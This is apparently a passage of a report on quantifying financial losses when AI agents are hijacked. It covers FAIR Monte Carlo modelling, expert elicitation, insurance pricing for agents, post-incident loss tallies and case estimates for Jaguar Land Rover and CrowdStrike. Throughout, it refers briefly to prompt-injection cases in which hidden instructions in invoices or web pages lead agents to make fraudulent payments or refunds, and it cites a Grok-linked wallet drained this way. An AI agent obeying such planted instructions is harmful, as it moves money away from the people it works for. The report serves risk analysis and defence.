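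Human cover and lost sales together cost $27,000 a day, or $189,000 for a week, more than four times the $45,000 cost of the refund attack and its clean-up. The estimate for human cover may be unrealistic. Staff normally handle about 170 contacts an hour, and they would have to handle 500 an hour to answer another 4,000 in a day. A company that has cut its support team because the agent handles most contacts can't triple the team's output overnight. The same people may also be busy reviewing the 5,000 tickets from the attack.

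On these figures, the retailer would save money by answering nobody, because it would lose about 167 sales, worth $5,000 in profit, but avoid the $24,000 cost of human cover. However, this calculation omits customers who leave for good. If 2% of unanswered customers leave, and each would have brought $300 in future profit, answering 4,000 contacts keeps 80 customers worth $24,000 and saves another $2,000 in sales. Human cover then roughly pays for itself. But 120 of the 6,000 unanswered customers still leave, at a cost of $36,000, which makes lost customers the largest item in the estimate. The 2% is also the hardest number to check, because customers who leave rarely say why.

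The retailer can avoid most of this cost if it can safely switch off only part of the agent. If one in ten of the agent's contacts concerns a refund, removing its refund tool leaves staff with 1,000 extra contacts a day, at a cost of $6,000, while the agent keeps answering the rest. This makes sense after an attack that used only refunds, but it would be reckless after a stolen login, because the thief might still use everything else the agent can reach.

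## From one figure to a range: simulation and expert judgement

The refund attack costs the retailer $45,000 if the attack lasts exactly six hours, the retailer recovers exactly 40% of the refunds and each ticket costs exactly $6 to review. Before an attack, the retailer would know these numbers only roughly, so it can get a more useful estimate by giving each one a range and calculating the resulting range for the total. The Swiss telecoms company Swisscom made this change after a data breach. Its staff had tried to estimate security risks as single figures, but these showed little of the uncertainty, according to ISACA's *Case Study*. In 2018 the security team learned of Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR), a method that produces ranges.

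### Frequency, loss size and random draws

Wang, Neil and Fenton describe FAIR as one of the most popular models for quantifying cyber risk. An analyst estimates how often a loss event happens and how much each one costs, then multiplies the two.

The analyst starts by describing a scenario. Under the FAIR Institute's *Cyber Risk Scenario Taxonomy* (2025), the description should state a period, an attacker and method, the asset at risk and the effect. For the bill-paying agent, the scenario might be that within the next year, criminals hide instructions in invoices and get the agent to pay them.

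In the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), the frequency of loss events depends on the frequency of attempts and on susceptibility, the share of attempts that cause a loss. For an AI agent, these are the number of attacks that reach it and the attack success rate. Susceptibility in turn depends on the attacker's capability and the strength of the defence. A success rate measured with amateur attackers may therefore be far lower than the rate professionals would achieve.

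FAIR also divides losses into primary and secondary, but this division differs from the one between direct loss and secondary cost. The Center for Internet Security's *FAIR* counts lost productivity and incident response as primary losses, and fines and damage to reputation as secondary ones. An analyst who enters only the stolen money as the primary loss would therefore leave out the hours that staff spend tracing false payments.

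Experts give a range for each input, as TechTarget explains. In a Monte Carlo simulation, a computer draws a value at random from each range, calculates the loss, and repeats this thousands of times.

Suppose 20 attacks a year reach the bill-paying agent and 0.5% of them succeed, which gives one incident every ten years on average. Experts put the median loss per incident at $50,000 and are 90% sure that the loss from a given incident would be between $5,000 and $500,000. These figures are invented, and there is no cap on the loss for now. The simulation also needs a distribution shape. A common choice is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the loss follows a bell curve, so a loss of more than ten times the median is as likely as one of less than a tenth of it.

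In 10,000 simulated years, about 9,050 have no incident, 900 have one and 50 have two or more. Sorting the years by their losses gives a loss exceedance curve, which shows the chance of losing more than each amount:

| Amount | Chance of losing more in a year |
|---|---|
| $0 | 9.5% |
| $10,000 | 8.4% |
| $50,000 | 4.9% |
| $100,000 | 3.1% |
| $500,000 | 0.5% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.2% |

The Open Group's *Updates to the Open FAIR™ Body of Knowledge, Part 2* (2020) lists several ways to reduce such a result to one number, including the average, the most likely value, a point on the exceedance curve and the largest simulated loss. In this example, the average is about $13,300 a year, but the most likely value is $0. Losses exceed about $300,000 in one year in a hundred. The largest simulated loss is the least useful figure because it tends to grow with the number of years simulated. It would typically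 be around $4 million in 10,000 simulated years and over $20 million in a million.

The simulation held the frequency constant at 0.1 incidents a year. If that figure could be three times too high or too low, the average frequency would be 0.125, and the chances in the table would rise by up to a quarter.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Ordinary doubts about a few inputs are enough to produce a range as wide as $5,000 to $500,000. Suppose a hijacked agent makes two false $500 payments a minute for 50 minutes, causing a loss of $50,000. Suppose also that experts are 90% sure that the payment rate, the payment size and the running time are each within a factor of 3 of these invented values. The agent might run for 17 minutes or for 150, for example.

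If the inputs are independent, an error in one will often partly cancel an error in another. For equally uncertain lognormal inputs, the uncertainty of the product, on a log scale, grows with the square root of the number of inputs. Three inputs that are each uncertain by a factor of 3 therefore make the loss uncertain by a factor of 3^√3, or about 6.7. If all three are always high or low together, their errors don't cancel and the factor is 3³, or 27.

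| | Independent inputs | Inputs that move together |
|---|---|---|
| Median loss | $50,000 | $50,000 |
| 90% range | $7,500 to $335,000 | $1,900 to $1,350,000 |
| Mean loss | $98,000 | $372,000 |

The experts' range of a factor of 10 lies between these cases. A correlation of only about 0.23 between the logarithms of each pair of inputs would produce it, and that correlation is easy to believe if attackers wait for nights and weekends. As with the average exposure and loss rate earlier, inputs that rise together increase the mean, here almost fourfold, but don't change the median.

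Adding detail to a model can make its estimate more uncertain. Multiplying ten independent inputs, each uncertain by a factor of 3, gives a result uncertain by a factor of 32. An analyst who replaces one of these inputs with four smaller ones gains precision only if each of the four is known to within a factor of about 1.7.

### Why the mean depends on rare cases

If the loss per incident has a median of $50,000 and a 90% range of $5,000 to $500,000, the mean is about $133,000. Only one incident in four costs more than that. The cheaper half of incidents contributes 8% of the mean, while the worst 5%, which cost $1.07 million each on average, contribute 40%. The 99th percentile is about $1.3 million. Because that percentile is per incident rather than per year, a loss that large happens about once in a thousand years if there is one incident every ten years.

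A company that relies on its own records is therefore likely to underestimate its losses. After ten such incidents, there is still a 60% chance that none was among the worst 5%. In that case, its recorded average loss will probably be around $84,000, well below the true mean.

Experts can't easily supply what the records lack, because the mean is very sensitive to the ends of their range. If they widen it to $2,500–$1 million, the median stays at $50,000 but the mean almost doubles, to $262,000. Few people can confidently say which of the two ranges is right.

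A hard cap on the money the agent can reach removes much of this problem. With a cap of $200,000, the mean loss falls from $133,000 to about $78,000, and the company no longer needs to know how bad the worst incidents would be without the cap.

The shape of the distribution matters too. According to pyfair, an open-source FAIR program, analysts most often use the BetaPERT distribution, which they define by a minimum, a most likely value and a maximum. Its mean is:

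mean = (minimum + 4 × most likely value + maximum) / 6

With a minimum of $5,000, a most likely value of $50,000 and a maximum of $500,000, the mean is $117,500, close to the lognormal's $133,000. But this distribution never produces a loss above $500,000, whereas one in twenty lognormal losses is larger. An analyst who enters an expert's 90% range as the minimum and maximum therefore rules out the 10% of cases that the expert expected to fall outside it. The Open Group used to have analysts state how confident they were in the most likely value. In the revised standard, the choice of distribution conveys that confidence instead, so it deserves as much scrutiny as the numbers.

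### Combining experts who disagree

The experts' ranges can reflect randomness in the system itself or a lack of knowledge about it, a distinction Enríquez (2025) makes in *An Artificial Intelligence Value at Risk Approach*. A company might not know whether its agent will be hijacked next year even if it knows the exact probability, and in practice it doesn't know the probability either.

A six-step method from the organisation SaferAI deals only with the lack of knowledge. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, designed it to estimate how much AI models help attackers:

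1. Choose scenarios that represent the wider risk. For cyberattacks, the team narrowed down 560 possible combinations of attacker, target and method.
2. Break each scenario into the number of attackers, the attempts each makes per year, the probability that each step of the attack succeeds, and the damage.
3. Estimate these inputs for attackers who use little or no AI.
4. Choose evidence about AI models that bears on each input, such as scores on a test of hacking skill.
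5. Ask experts how the inputs would change if attackers had a model that could solve tasks of a given difficulty.
6. Combine the answers in a Monte Carlo simulation.

The team has tested the method in depth only on cyberattacks. A company could adapt it to a hijacked agent by using attack success rates as the evidence in step 4. Experts would still need to turn those rates into yearly probabilities.

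For each input, each expert gives the lowest and highest plausible values, a best guess, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. The experts first answer alone, then discuss their answers and revise them. This procedure, the IDEA protocol, is meant to reduce overconfidence, but one scenario can take experts up to a month of part-time work.

In each simulation draw, the computer picks one expert at random, with equal chances, and takes every input from that expert's revised answers instead of averaging the answers input by input. Suppose one expert thinks a hijacking has a 1% chance and would cost $20,000, and another thinks it has a 10% chance and would cost $200,000 (invented figures). Their expected losses are $200 and $20,000, which average $10,100. Averaging each input first would give 5.5% × $110,000 = $6,050. Using one expert at a time accounts for the fact that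 someone who is pessimistic about one input is often pessimistic about the others. But it also gives a badly mistaken expert the same weight as everyone else.

Murray and colleagues tested whether reviewers were paying attention by giving one cybersecurity expert twelve probabilities, three of which they had falsified along with the reasoning behind them. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but they tested only one person, and a wrong estimate can still look plausible to an expert.

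The team also tried language models as substitutes for experts, giving one model five different professional profiles. Its estimates closely followed those of one of two human groups. But the five profiles probably share many of the model's errors, so close agreement among them would be weak evidence that their estimates are right.

Because the simulation covers only uncertainty about the inputs, it gives a range for the average yearly damage, not for the damage in a particular year. If every expert were certain that a hijacking had a 1% yearly chance and would cost $1 million, each draw would give $10,000, with no spread. In any given year, however, the company would lose either nothing or $1 million. Murray and colleagues warn that their method probably underestimates the total risk where extreme losses are common, and they advise modelling those losses separately. They also leave out the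 link between the number of attackers and the chance of success, although an easy target should attract more attempts.

### A score that looks like money

A simulation can produce a range without producing a loss estimate. Karim, Sitharaman and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk*, propose a formula called FRIESA-K:

risk = (F × R × E × S × A) / K

F is the frequency of the threat, R is how easily it can reach the system, E is how exploitable the weakness is, S is the severity of the final consequence and A is how far the harm spreads. K measures how much the controls reduce the probability of a catastrophe. It is the probability without them divided by the probability with them, both calculated from a model in which the system moves at random between states such as compromised, detected and recovered.

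In one example, a corrupted record or a hidden instruction triggers a failure in a bank's agent that processes loan documents. The controls lower the probability of a catastrophe within 0.75 seconds from about 30% to 22%, which gives a K of 1.339. The risk is 966,412. In 5,000 simulated runs, the mean was 954,231 and the 95th percentile was 2,348,066.

Karim and colleagues say that these figures are only for comparison and are not calibrated to money, though anyone who saw them in a bank's risk report would probably take them for dollars. The size of the score comes mostly from a default severity of 900,000, and doubling that input would double the score. The 95th percentile is also uncalibrated, because the simulation varies the inputs around values that nobody has measured.

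The score can still help the bank choose between safeguards. When the team weakened one control at a time, weaker detection raised the bank agent's score the most. This ranking of controls does not depend on the unit of severity. To turn the score into an expected loss, the bank would need a severity in dollars, a frequency per year and a way to handle dependence between the factors, which the team currently treats as independent.

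### What underwriters think without claims data

Insurers have to set prices even though they have few claims to learn from. In 2025 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents underwriting businesses in the Lloyd's insurance market, asked its members about 65 ways AI could cause a loss. It received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters, and published results for the four scenarios with the most answers. Some of these scenarios may have had as few as six answers. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers often don't know how their customers use AI.

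In the scenario closest to an agent incident, malfunctioning AI takes a company's systems offline and interrupts its business. Underwriters rated the size of the loss at 2.87 out of 5, which the association labelled "minor". But a quarter of them thought the loss could reach the full policy limit. Another quarter expected up to 50% of the limit, and 37.5% expected up to 15%.

The label doesn't show how much the large answers matter. If we take each answer at its upper end and count the remaining eighth of respondents as zero, the average is 43% of the policy limit. More than half of that comes from the quarter of respondents who thought a full-limit loss was possible.

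That quarter may be only two people. Nearly all the percentages for this scenario are multiples of 12.5%, which suggests eight respondents, or sixteen at most, because no scenario had more than 19. If there were eight, one changed answer could have moved the rating from "minor" to "medium", which starts at 3.

The association also multiplied the size rating by a plausibility rating of 3.42 out of 5 to get an overall impact of 9.82 out of 25. It notes that none of these ratings rest on actuarial calculations. Multiplying ratings can also give very different risks the same score. A very unlikely loss of the full limit and a very likely trivial loss would both score 5, although an insurer would need far more capital for the first.

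Underwriters may also overestimate how well their customers manage AI risk. In *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026) note that nearly half of the Lloyd's underwriters surveyed considered customers' management of AI risk adequate, while only one in five businesses in another survey reported a mature system for governing autonomous agents.

### Three ways to build a premium

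Zhu proposes replacing the missing claims history with five kinds of evidence: what each agent is permitted to do, how well its controls work, a library of loss scenarios, the cost of similar claims in other lines of insurance, and which suppliers the customers share. An agent's permissions affect the price more than the customer's revenue does, so a large firm whose agent only drafts reports could pay less than a small one whose agent sends payments.

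Trout and colleagues put similar evidence into a formula:

premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) / (1 − profit margin)

The exposure here is how much the customer uses AI, not the most that an agent's permissions allow it to lose. The next two factors adjust for the agent's design and its industry, and the last is a surcharge for losses that hit many customers at once. Performance tests supply the probability. Deliberate attacks by testers show how large a loss can become. Suppose the first three factors give an expected loss of $10,000 a year, and the adjustments are 0.8 for good controls, 1.5 for financial services and 1.2 for accumulation. With a 10% profit margin, the premium is $16,000. (These figures are invented.)

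An insurer can test the current version of an agent, while claims data describe older versions. Tests also distinguish between two agents built on the same model. But an insurer that used a published attack success rate as the probability would repeat the mistake of treating it as a yearly frequency. The severity that testers find also depends on how hard they tried. Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, sells insurance for AI agents, so it has an interest in showing that insurers can price the risk.

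Xu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable*, add an explicit charge for rare, large losses:

premium = (1 + θ) × expected loss + λ × average loss in the worst 5% of cases

Here θ is a margin on the expected loss and λ sets the size of the tail charge. The insurer prices each task from the customer, the type of work and records of the tool calls that agents made on similar tasks. In a simulated portfolio, this reduced the average pricing error from $17,700 to $569 compared with charging every user of a product the same price. Premiums without an adequate tail charge still failed to cover claims and administration almost every time. Premiums were sufficient in 23.8% of cases with a λ of 0.3 and in 79.8% with a λ of 1, but fewer customers bought the insurance at those prices.

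The bill-paying company with one incident every ten years shows why. Its expected loss is $13,300 a year, and its average loss in the worst 5% of years is about $250,000. With a θ of 20% (an invented margin) and a λ of 0.3, it would pay about $91,000 a year, almost seven times its expected loss. Xu and colleagues calibrated the loss sizes with scenarios and public incidents instead of insurance claims, and they warn that the results are not final rates.

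In a third proposal, the insurer chooses how much of the tail risk to include in its price. *Insurance as AI Risk Infrastructure* (2026) simulates a premium made up of expected loss, expenses and a charge for stress losses. The simulation applies a multiplier of 12 to catastrophic losses, but the insurer prices in only 13% of that multiplier, which raises the stress charge by a factor of 1 + 12 × 0.13 = 2.56. Both the 12 and the 13% are assumptions, and a real insurer would have no claims from which to estimate either.

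### When every customer has the same model

The $91,000 premium would be excessive for an insurer with thousands of independent customers. In *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk*, Leung, Zhang and colleagues (2026) list such independence among six conditions that make a risk insurable. They consider dependence on a few AI models the clearest new threat to that independence. Trout and colleagues report that three providers account for more than 80% of deployments.

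Adding customers does not remove the risk from a shared model, as the example of 10,000 agents showed earlier. Xu and colleagues give a formula for what remains. If a shared failure happens with probability q in a year, the variance of the average loss per customer approaches this amount as the number of customers grows:

q × (1 − q) × (average loss in a shared failure − average loss otherwise)²

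In the example, the average loss per agent has a standard deviation of about $10 if the losses are independent and $995 if one failure affects all the agents together.

A modest accumulation surcharge looks inadequate if losses are shared. Beyond the expected loss of $100 per agent, the insurer in the example needs about $20 of capital per agent if losses are independent and $9,900 if they are shared. If investors require an 8% annual return (an invented rate), that capital costs $1.60 per agent a year in the independent case and about $790 in the shared case. A surcharge of 20% on the expected loss would raise only $20.

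Real portfolios lie between these extremes. Trout and colleagues think accumulation risk is currently low or manageable through exclusions, but expect this to change quickly. They recommend that insurers exclude losses from failures at the companies that supply the models. Some insurers are already discussing exclusions for events in which one model causes losses at many organisations, according to a Reuters report that Carrier Management published in August 2026.

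An exclusion protects the insurer by leaving the loss with its customers. A company with such a policy should therefore include the full cost of the shared failure in its own loss curve, even if the insurer has left it out of the premium.

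## How losses are tallied after an incident

Once the false refunds have stopped, the retailer from the earlier example can replace its assumptions with records. Its loss total will still change for months as late costs arrive, and some costs will remain estimates even after that.

### Adding up one incident

The retailer first has to determine when the attack began and ended. Staff usually notice an attack some time after the first harmful action, so they have to search back through the logs. In an invented example, staff notice false refunds on a Saturday afternoon and trace them to that morning. Two weeks later, a wider search finds 40 more from earlier in the month, when the attackers were testing their method.

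The payment log lists 340 refunds on Saturday with no matching return, but 30 of them went to customers whose returns were still in the post. That leaves 310 false refunds of $80 each, or $24,800. The agent probably makes a few bad refunds on an ordinary day too, so a tally of what the attack cost should subtract the usual number.

The retailer then subtracts what it has recovered and adds the secondary costs. The table shows the tally at three dates.

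| Item | After 3 days | After 1 month | After 6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| False refunds | $24,800 | $28,000 | $28,000 |
| Recovered | $0 | −$8,000 | −$11,200 |
| Staff time | $10,000 | $30,000 | $32,000 |
| Outside investigators | $0 | $15,000 | $18,000 |
| Compensation to customers | $0 | $2,000 | $9,000 |
| Lost business | $0 | $5,000 | $5,000 |
| Total | $34,800 | $72,000 | $80,800 |

The total more than doubles after the first count, although the attackers have already finished by then. Most of the increase comes from bills and claims that nobody had sent by day three.

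Two of these items, staff time and lost business, depend on judgement. The retailer could reasonably report $60,800 instead of $80,800 if $20,000 of the staff time was salary it would have paid anyway, unless the review kept those employees from other useful work. Lost business is the difference between actual sales and the sales the retailer would have made without the attack, which have to be estimated because no log records them.

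### The rules for European financial firms

Financial firms in the European Union have common rules for such tallies. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act, a law on technology risks in finance, supervisors can ask a firm what major technology incidents cost it in a year. The *Joint Guidelines on the estimation of aggregated annual costs and losses* (2024), issued by the EU's three supervisory authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets (the ESAs), explain how to estimate that amount. They have applied since 19 May 2025.

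For each major incident, a firm estimates the gross cost and the recoveries separately. It reports both figures for each incident, along with their totals across all incidents. The separate figures are useful because a net loss of €20,000 could come from a small theft or from a large one that the bank mostly reversed. The firm includes every incident it has classified as major, whether the cause was a hijacked agent or a failed server.

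The figures should come from the firm's accounts and include provisions, which are sums set aside for costs it expects. If a bank sets aside €90,000 for compensation in one year and pays €130,000 in the next (invented figures), it adds the extra €40,000 to the second year's estimate and leaves the first unchanged. Finding the full cost of one incident therefore means adding up its entries from several years, which can be matched because the firm has to use the same reference code each time.

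A firm counts an incident in the year it submits its final report on it. Suppose a bank's agent sends false payments in December 2026 and the bank submits its final report in January 2027. Read literally, the rules would leave the incident out of the 2026 estimate, and they would leave the December losses out of the 2027 estimate because it relies on the 2027 accounts. A supervisor would presumably expect the bank to include the losses in one of the estimates, but two banks could handle the same case differently.

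The ESAs refer to a separate regulation, the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), for the types of cost that count. The guidelines themselves cover only major incidents and the firm's own losses. A firm's total would leave out a hundred unrelated incidents that cost €5,000 each if the firm classified none of them as major. It would also leave out any loss that falls on someone else, such as a broker's customer whose trading agent sells shares because of a fake headline.

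### An estimate from outside: Jaguar Land Rover

Someone without access to a company's accounts has to model the loss. The best-documented recent example is a cyberattack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover (JLR). It didn't involve an AI agent, but the same method would suit a company that can't work because its agents are offline. In late August 2025, the attack led JLR to shut down its systems, and its main UK plants stopped making cars for about five weeks. In October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025), a British non-profit, estimated the cost to the UK at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion. The insurance industry funds the Centre, according to DW.

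Most of the estimate is business interruption, which the Centre calculates as lost profit plus fixed costs. For example, a factory might sell £100 million of cars a week, spend £70 million on parts and £20 million on rent and salaries, and keep £10 million as profit. If it stops for a week, it doesn't need the parts, but it still pays the £20 million and misses the £10 million in profit, so it loses £30 million rather than the full £100 million in sales.

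The Cyber Monitoring Centre estimated a loss of £108 million for each week without production at JLR's UK plants. JLR made almost 5,000 fewer vehicles than normal in each such week, so the loss is roughly £22,000 per vehicle. Analysts cited by Reuters had estimated about £50 million a week, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. The analysts may have counted different things, such as profit without fixed costs.

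The Centre assumed that production would recover in a straight line from 8 October to early January 2026, a period of almost 13 weeks. On a straight line from zero, the average week loses half its production. A rough version of the calculation is then:

5 weeks × £108 million + 12.7 weeks × ½ × £108 million ≈ £1.2 billion

The actual model also included three months of extra production afterwards, which had little effect on the total. Besides JLR's lost production, the Centre counted the cost of responding to the attack, the cost of restoring the computer systems to their earlier state, and the losses of suppliers and dealers. A tally made this way leaves out the cost of any security improvements a company buys after an attack.

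The estimate depended most on the assumed date of full recovery. The Centre based that date partly on how long JLR had taken to restart after the first Covid lockdown, according to Computer Weekly's *Jaguar Land Rover attack to cost UK £1.9bn, say cyber monitors*. But JLR (2026) reported in February that production had returned to normal by mid-November. With that date, the rough calculation puts the cost of the recovery period at about £290 million instead of £690 million. Subtracting the £400 million difference from the published total gives £1.5 billion, just below the bottom of the range. The suppliers' losses would also fall, because the Centre modelled them with the same production assumptions. Errors in other inputs could push the total back up.

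The lost output is easier to check. UK vehicle production in September 2025 was about 54,300, down 35.9% or about 30,000 vehicles from a year earlier, according to industry figures in Tyre News. If JLR lost 5,000 vehicles a week, it would account for about 21,000 of that drop, which fits the industry association's view that the attack caused most of it.

The rough calculation suggests that JLR itself bears more than half of the £1.9 billion, with most of the rest falling on its suppliers and dealers. Many of those suppliers may have to bear their own losses, because insurance often covers the failure of a supplier but not the loss of an important customer, as the Centre points out in *Jaguar Land Rover attack most economically damaging cyber event to hit UK* (Wells, 2025). The estimate also omits losses outside the UK, including those at JLR's own foreign plants. The Centre leaves out fines,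 legal liability, apology payments and harm to individuals too, arguing that these amounts are rarely known soon after an attack and often only move money from one party to another (Assured, 2025). That makes sense for a national total, but a fine is still a cost to the company that pays it.

### What JLR's accounts add

JLR has not published a total for the attack, and its accounts support very different figures.

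| What the figure counts | Amount |
|---|---|
| Costs of the attack that JLR listed separately | £260 million |
| Profit shortfall from July to December, compared with April to June | about £1.5 billion |
| Fall in profit over the whole financial year | about £2.5 billion |
| Centre's estimate for all UK organisations | £1.9 billion |

The £260 million consists of £196 million for July to September, reported by ComplexDiscovery, and £64 million for the following quarter. It leaves out the profit on cars that JLR never built. InternetUA's *Найдорожча кібератака в історії Британії* (2026) cites The New York Times for a figure of about $350 million for JLR's own loss. That figure probably comes from the same £260 million, which was worth about that much in dollars.

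The largest figure is the fall in JLR's annual profit before tax and exceptional items, from £2.5 billion to £14 million (JLR, 2026). But JLR also blames US tariffs, competition in China and the planned end of its old Jaguar models, so only part of the fall belongs in the tally.

The £1.5 billion figure depends on a guess that, without the attack, JLR would have repeated its April-to-June profit of £351 million in each of the next two quarters. It instead lost £485 million and £310 million, a shortfall of almost £1.5 billion. This comparison accounts for the tariffs and the end of the old models only to the extent that they had already hurt profits by June. It overstates the loss if some customers just bought their cars a few months later. It also covers JLR's worldwide business, so it can't confirm or refute an estimate for the UK.

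News reports sometimes attribute such a figure to the wrong party. TechRadar's *Jaguar Land Rover cyberattack could be the costliest in UK history* gives the £1.9 billion as the cost to the company and adds that £1.5 billion of it came from government loans. The government had guaranteed a commercial loan of that size, but JLR had not drawn on it by the end of March 2026, so no one had lost money on it.

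### What AI incident databases record

Most incidents involving AI agents have neither published accounts nor an outside estimate, so researchers often start from databases that collect news reports about harm from AI systems. The AI Incident Database, for example, groups the reports about the Grok wallet theft under a single incident number, even though the reports give different values for the tokens.

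Each entry in the OECD's monitor includes a summary that a language model writes from the news reports. The entry also lists the industry, who was affected, the type of harm and the task the AI system was doing. It has no separate field for the amount lost, so any figure has to come from the summary. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's content as its official view.

An incident entry can report losses without the details needed to tally them. A July 2026 entry in the OECD's incident monitor, *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments*, covers hidden payment instructions that the security firm Zscaler found on live websites. According to its summary, the attacks caused agents to make unauthorised payments and resulted in financial losses, and the monitor classifies the harm as having already happened. But the entry doesn't give the amount lost, the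 number of payments or any victim. An analyst could count it as one incident, or as two because Zscaler found two campaigns, but couldn't enter an amount for the loss.

An entry that gives an amount can still be unsuitable for a tally. The OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* values the stolen tokens at $150,000 to $200,000 in one paragraph and at about $155,000 to $180,000 in the next. It doesn't mention that the thief returned most of the money. With a recovery rate of 80%, copying either range into a table of net losses would overstate the loss fivefold.

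### Why the average of reported losses misleads

Journalists are more likely to write about a large loss than a small one. The effect on the average can be enormous, as an invented example with 1,000 incidents shows:

| Loss per incident | Incidents | Chance of a news report | Reported incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | 900 | 1% | 9 |
| $20,000 | 90 | 10% | 9 |
| $500,000 | 10 | 80% | 8 |

The true average loss is $7,700. The average of the 26 reported incidents is about $161,000, or 21 times as much. The general relationship is:

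reported average = true average + covariance of loss and chance of a report ÷ average chance of a report

The covariance is positive if larger losses are more likely to become public. Halving every chance in the table would leave the reported average at about $161,000, because the error in that average depends on how likely large losses are to become public relative to small ones.

The same reports understate how often incidents happen, since they include only 26 of 1,000. The two errors partly cancel in the total, which is $4.2 million in the reports and $7.7 million in reality. An insurer that multiplied the reported average loss by a good estimate of the true number of incidents would make a much larger error, expecting losses of $161 million.

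Selective reporting can also lower the average. A company that has lost a lot to refund fraud may keep quiet, while customers post screenshots of a chatbot that gave them a free snack. If 5% of the small losses in the example, 1% of the medium ones and 0.1% of the large ones became public, the reported average would be only about $1,500. Selective reporting is more likely to raise the average for crypto wallets, because anyone can see a large transfer on a public blockchain. It may well lower the average for customer-service agents.

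An analyst who knew how likely losses of each size were to be reported could correct the average by giving more weight to the sizes that are rarely reported. Nobody has measured these likelihoods for AI agents. Compulsory reporting, as in the European rules, makes publicity less of a factor in which incidents are reported, but if the rule covers only major incidents, the average reported loss will still be higher than the average for all incidents.

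### The claim of a $45 million loss

A widely repeated claim is that manipulated AI trading agents lost $45 million in 2026, far more than any of the documented losses from hijacked agents. Noda gives a version of this story in *The $45M AI Agent Exploit That Changed DeFi Security Forever*, a post on the blog of BlockEden.xyz, which sells blockchain services to projects that use AI agents.

In this account, attackers manipulated the prices of thinly traded crypto tokens. Trading agents treated those prices as real and made the trades the attackers had predicted. Other agents reacted to those trades, and within minutes more than $45 million had left several liquidity pools, the shared funds that people trade against. The attackers would have corrupted the price data without breaking into the agents or the pools' software. Much of the loss would have fallen on people who had put money into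 the pools, so even if the amount is right, it isn't simply what the agents' owners lost.

An attack like this is possible, but Noda's post gives no evidence or source for the $45 million and doesn't name the pool, agent or token involved. It dates the attack to "early 2026" in one place and to April in another. A theft on a public blockchain would leave a record, so a well-supported account could identify the transactions and let readers value them. Reporters did this for the much smaller Grok theft, where they at least agreed on the number of tokens.

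The post also lists three other incidents, including a loss of about $40 million at Step Finance in January and one of $5 million at Makina Finance. Those two losses add up to about $45 million. This may be a coincidence, but someone could have added them together and a later writer could have mistaken the sum for a single attack. Even then, the sum would not be a total for hijacked agents, because Noda says the Makina attackers combined large short-term loans with price manipulation and doesn't mention a hijacked agent.

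Part of the Step Finance figure is also unexplained. Noda mentions unauthorised transfers of over 261,000 SOL, which would be worth about $21 million at the price of roughly $80 implied by reports on Lobstar Wilde a few weeks later. Either SOL was worth almost twice as much in January or the thieves took other assets too. Noda also attributes the Lobstar Wilde loss to an error in reading a quantity, whereas the agent's owner, Pash, traced it to a restart after which the agent had lost track of its holdings.

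Noda's account therefore doesn't support the $45 million, and an analyst should leave the figure out of loss data until someone identifies the transactions behind it. At quoted token prices, the losses of Grok, AIXBT and Lobstar Wilde average about $240,000, and adding the $45 million as a fourth case would raise the average to $11.4 million.

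## How well scenario estimates have matched outcomes

Nobody appears to have tested a published loss estimate for a hijacked agent against a later incident. Insurers would normally be the first to have the data, but in June 2026 the insurance broker Willis found that AI was not yet a stand-alone driver of cyber claims, according to Insurance Journal's *Doing its Job* (2026). The evidence therefore has to come from cyber insurance, banks and studies of expert judgement.

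This evidence applies only partly to hijacked agents. A software failure that hits many companies at once resembles a fault in a shared AI model, but the best-documented example was an accident that involved no attacker. Banks' operational losses are a closer match because they include fraud and runaway software, though banks had years of loss records that owners of agents lack. The studies of experts probably apply best, since people give ranges that are too narrow on most subjects researchers have tested.

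### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update that crashed Windows computers around the world. It released a fix within about an hour, but airlines cancelled or delayed more than 7,000 flights over several days. Early estimates of the cost are easy to confuse because some count what insurers would pay and others count what the affected businesses lost.

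*A Closer Look* (2024), published on 1 August by the reinsurance broker Guy Carpenter, gives the broker's own estimate and those of two modelling firms, CyberCube and Cyence. Coalition, an insurer, modelled the loss for US policyholders. Figures for Parametrix, another insurer, come from Insurance Journal's *Insured Losses From CrowdStrike Outage Could Reach $1.5B, CyberCube Says* (2024) and, for the total loss, the Society of Actuaries' *CrowdStrike Disruption*. The two highest insured figures come from Reuters' *Insurers to see limited hit from CrowdStrike disruption, Fitch says* (2024) and Insurance Insider US's *Microsoft/CrowdStrike industry loss likely in low single-digit billions*.

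| Estimate by | Amount | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| Guy Carpenter | $300 million to $1 billion | Insured loss |
| CyberCube | $400 million to $1.5 billion | Insured loss, including CrowdStrike's own policies |
| Parametrix | $540 million to $1.08 billion | Insured loss of Fortune 500 firms, without Microsoft |
| Coalition | $270 million to $960 million | Loss of US policyholders, before coverage limits |
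| Beazley's chief executive | Low single-digit billions | Insured loss |
| Fitch Ratings | Mid-to-high single-digit billions | Insured loss |
| Cyence | $1 billion to $3 billion | Economic loss |
| Parametrix | $5.4 billion | Direct loss of Fortune 500 firms, without Microsoft |

Later reports put the insured loss near the bottom of these figures but differ on how near. Howden Re's *Into the Cyberverse* (2025) puts it at 4.0% of annual cyber premiums. Using Guy Carpenter's estimate of $15.8 billion in premiums, that is about $630 million, which falls inside all four of the narrower insured ranges. But Araullo's *Cyber reinsurance market expands amid new capacity and competition* reports that Lockton Re, another reinsurance broker, found that insurers had lost less than the early estimates of $400 million to $1.5 billion because few claims materialised. Nearly a year after the outage, people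 in the industry called the financial impact negligible, according to Insurance Insider US's *The legacy of CrowdStrike's outage, one year on*.

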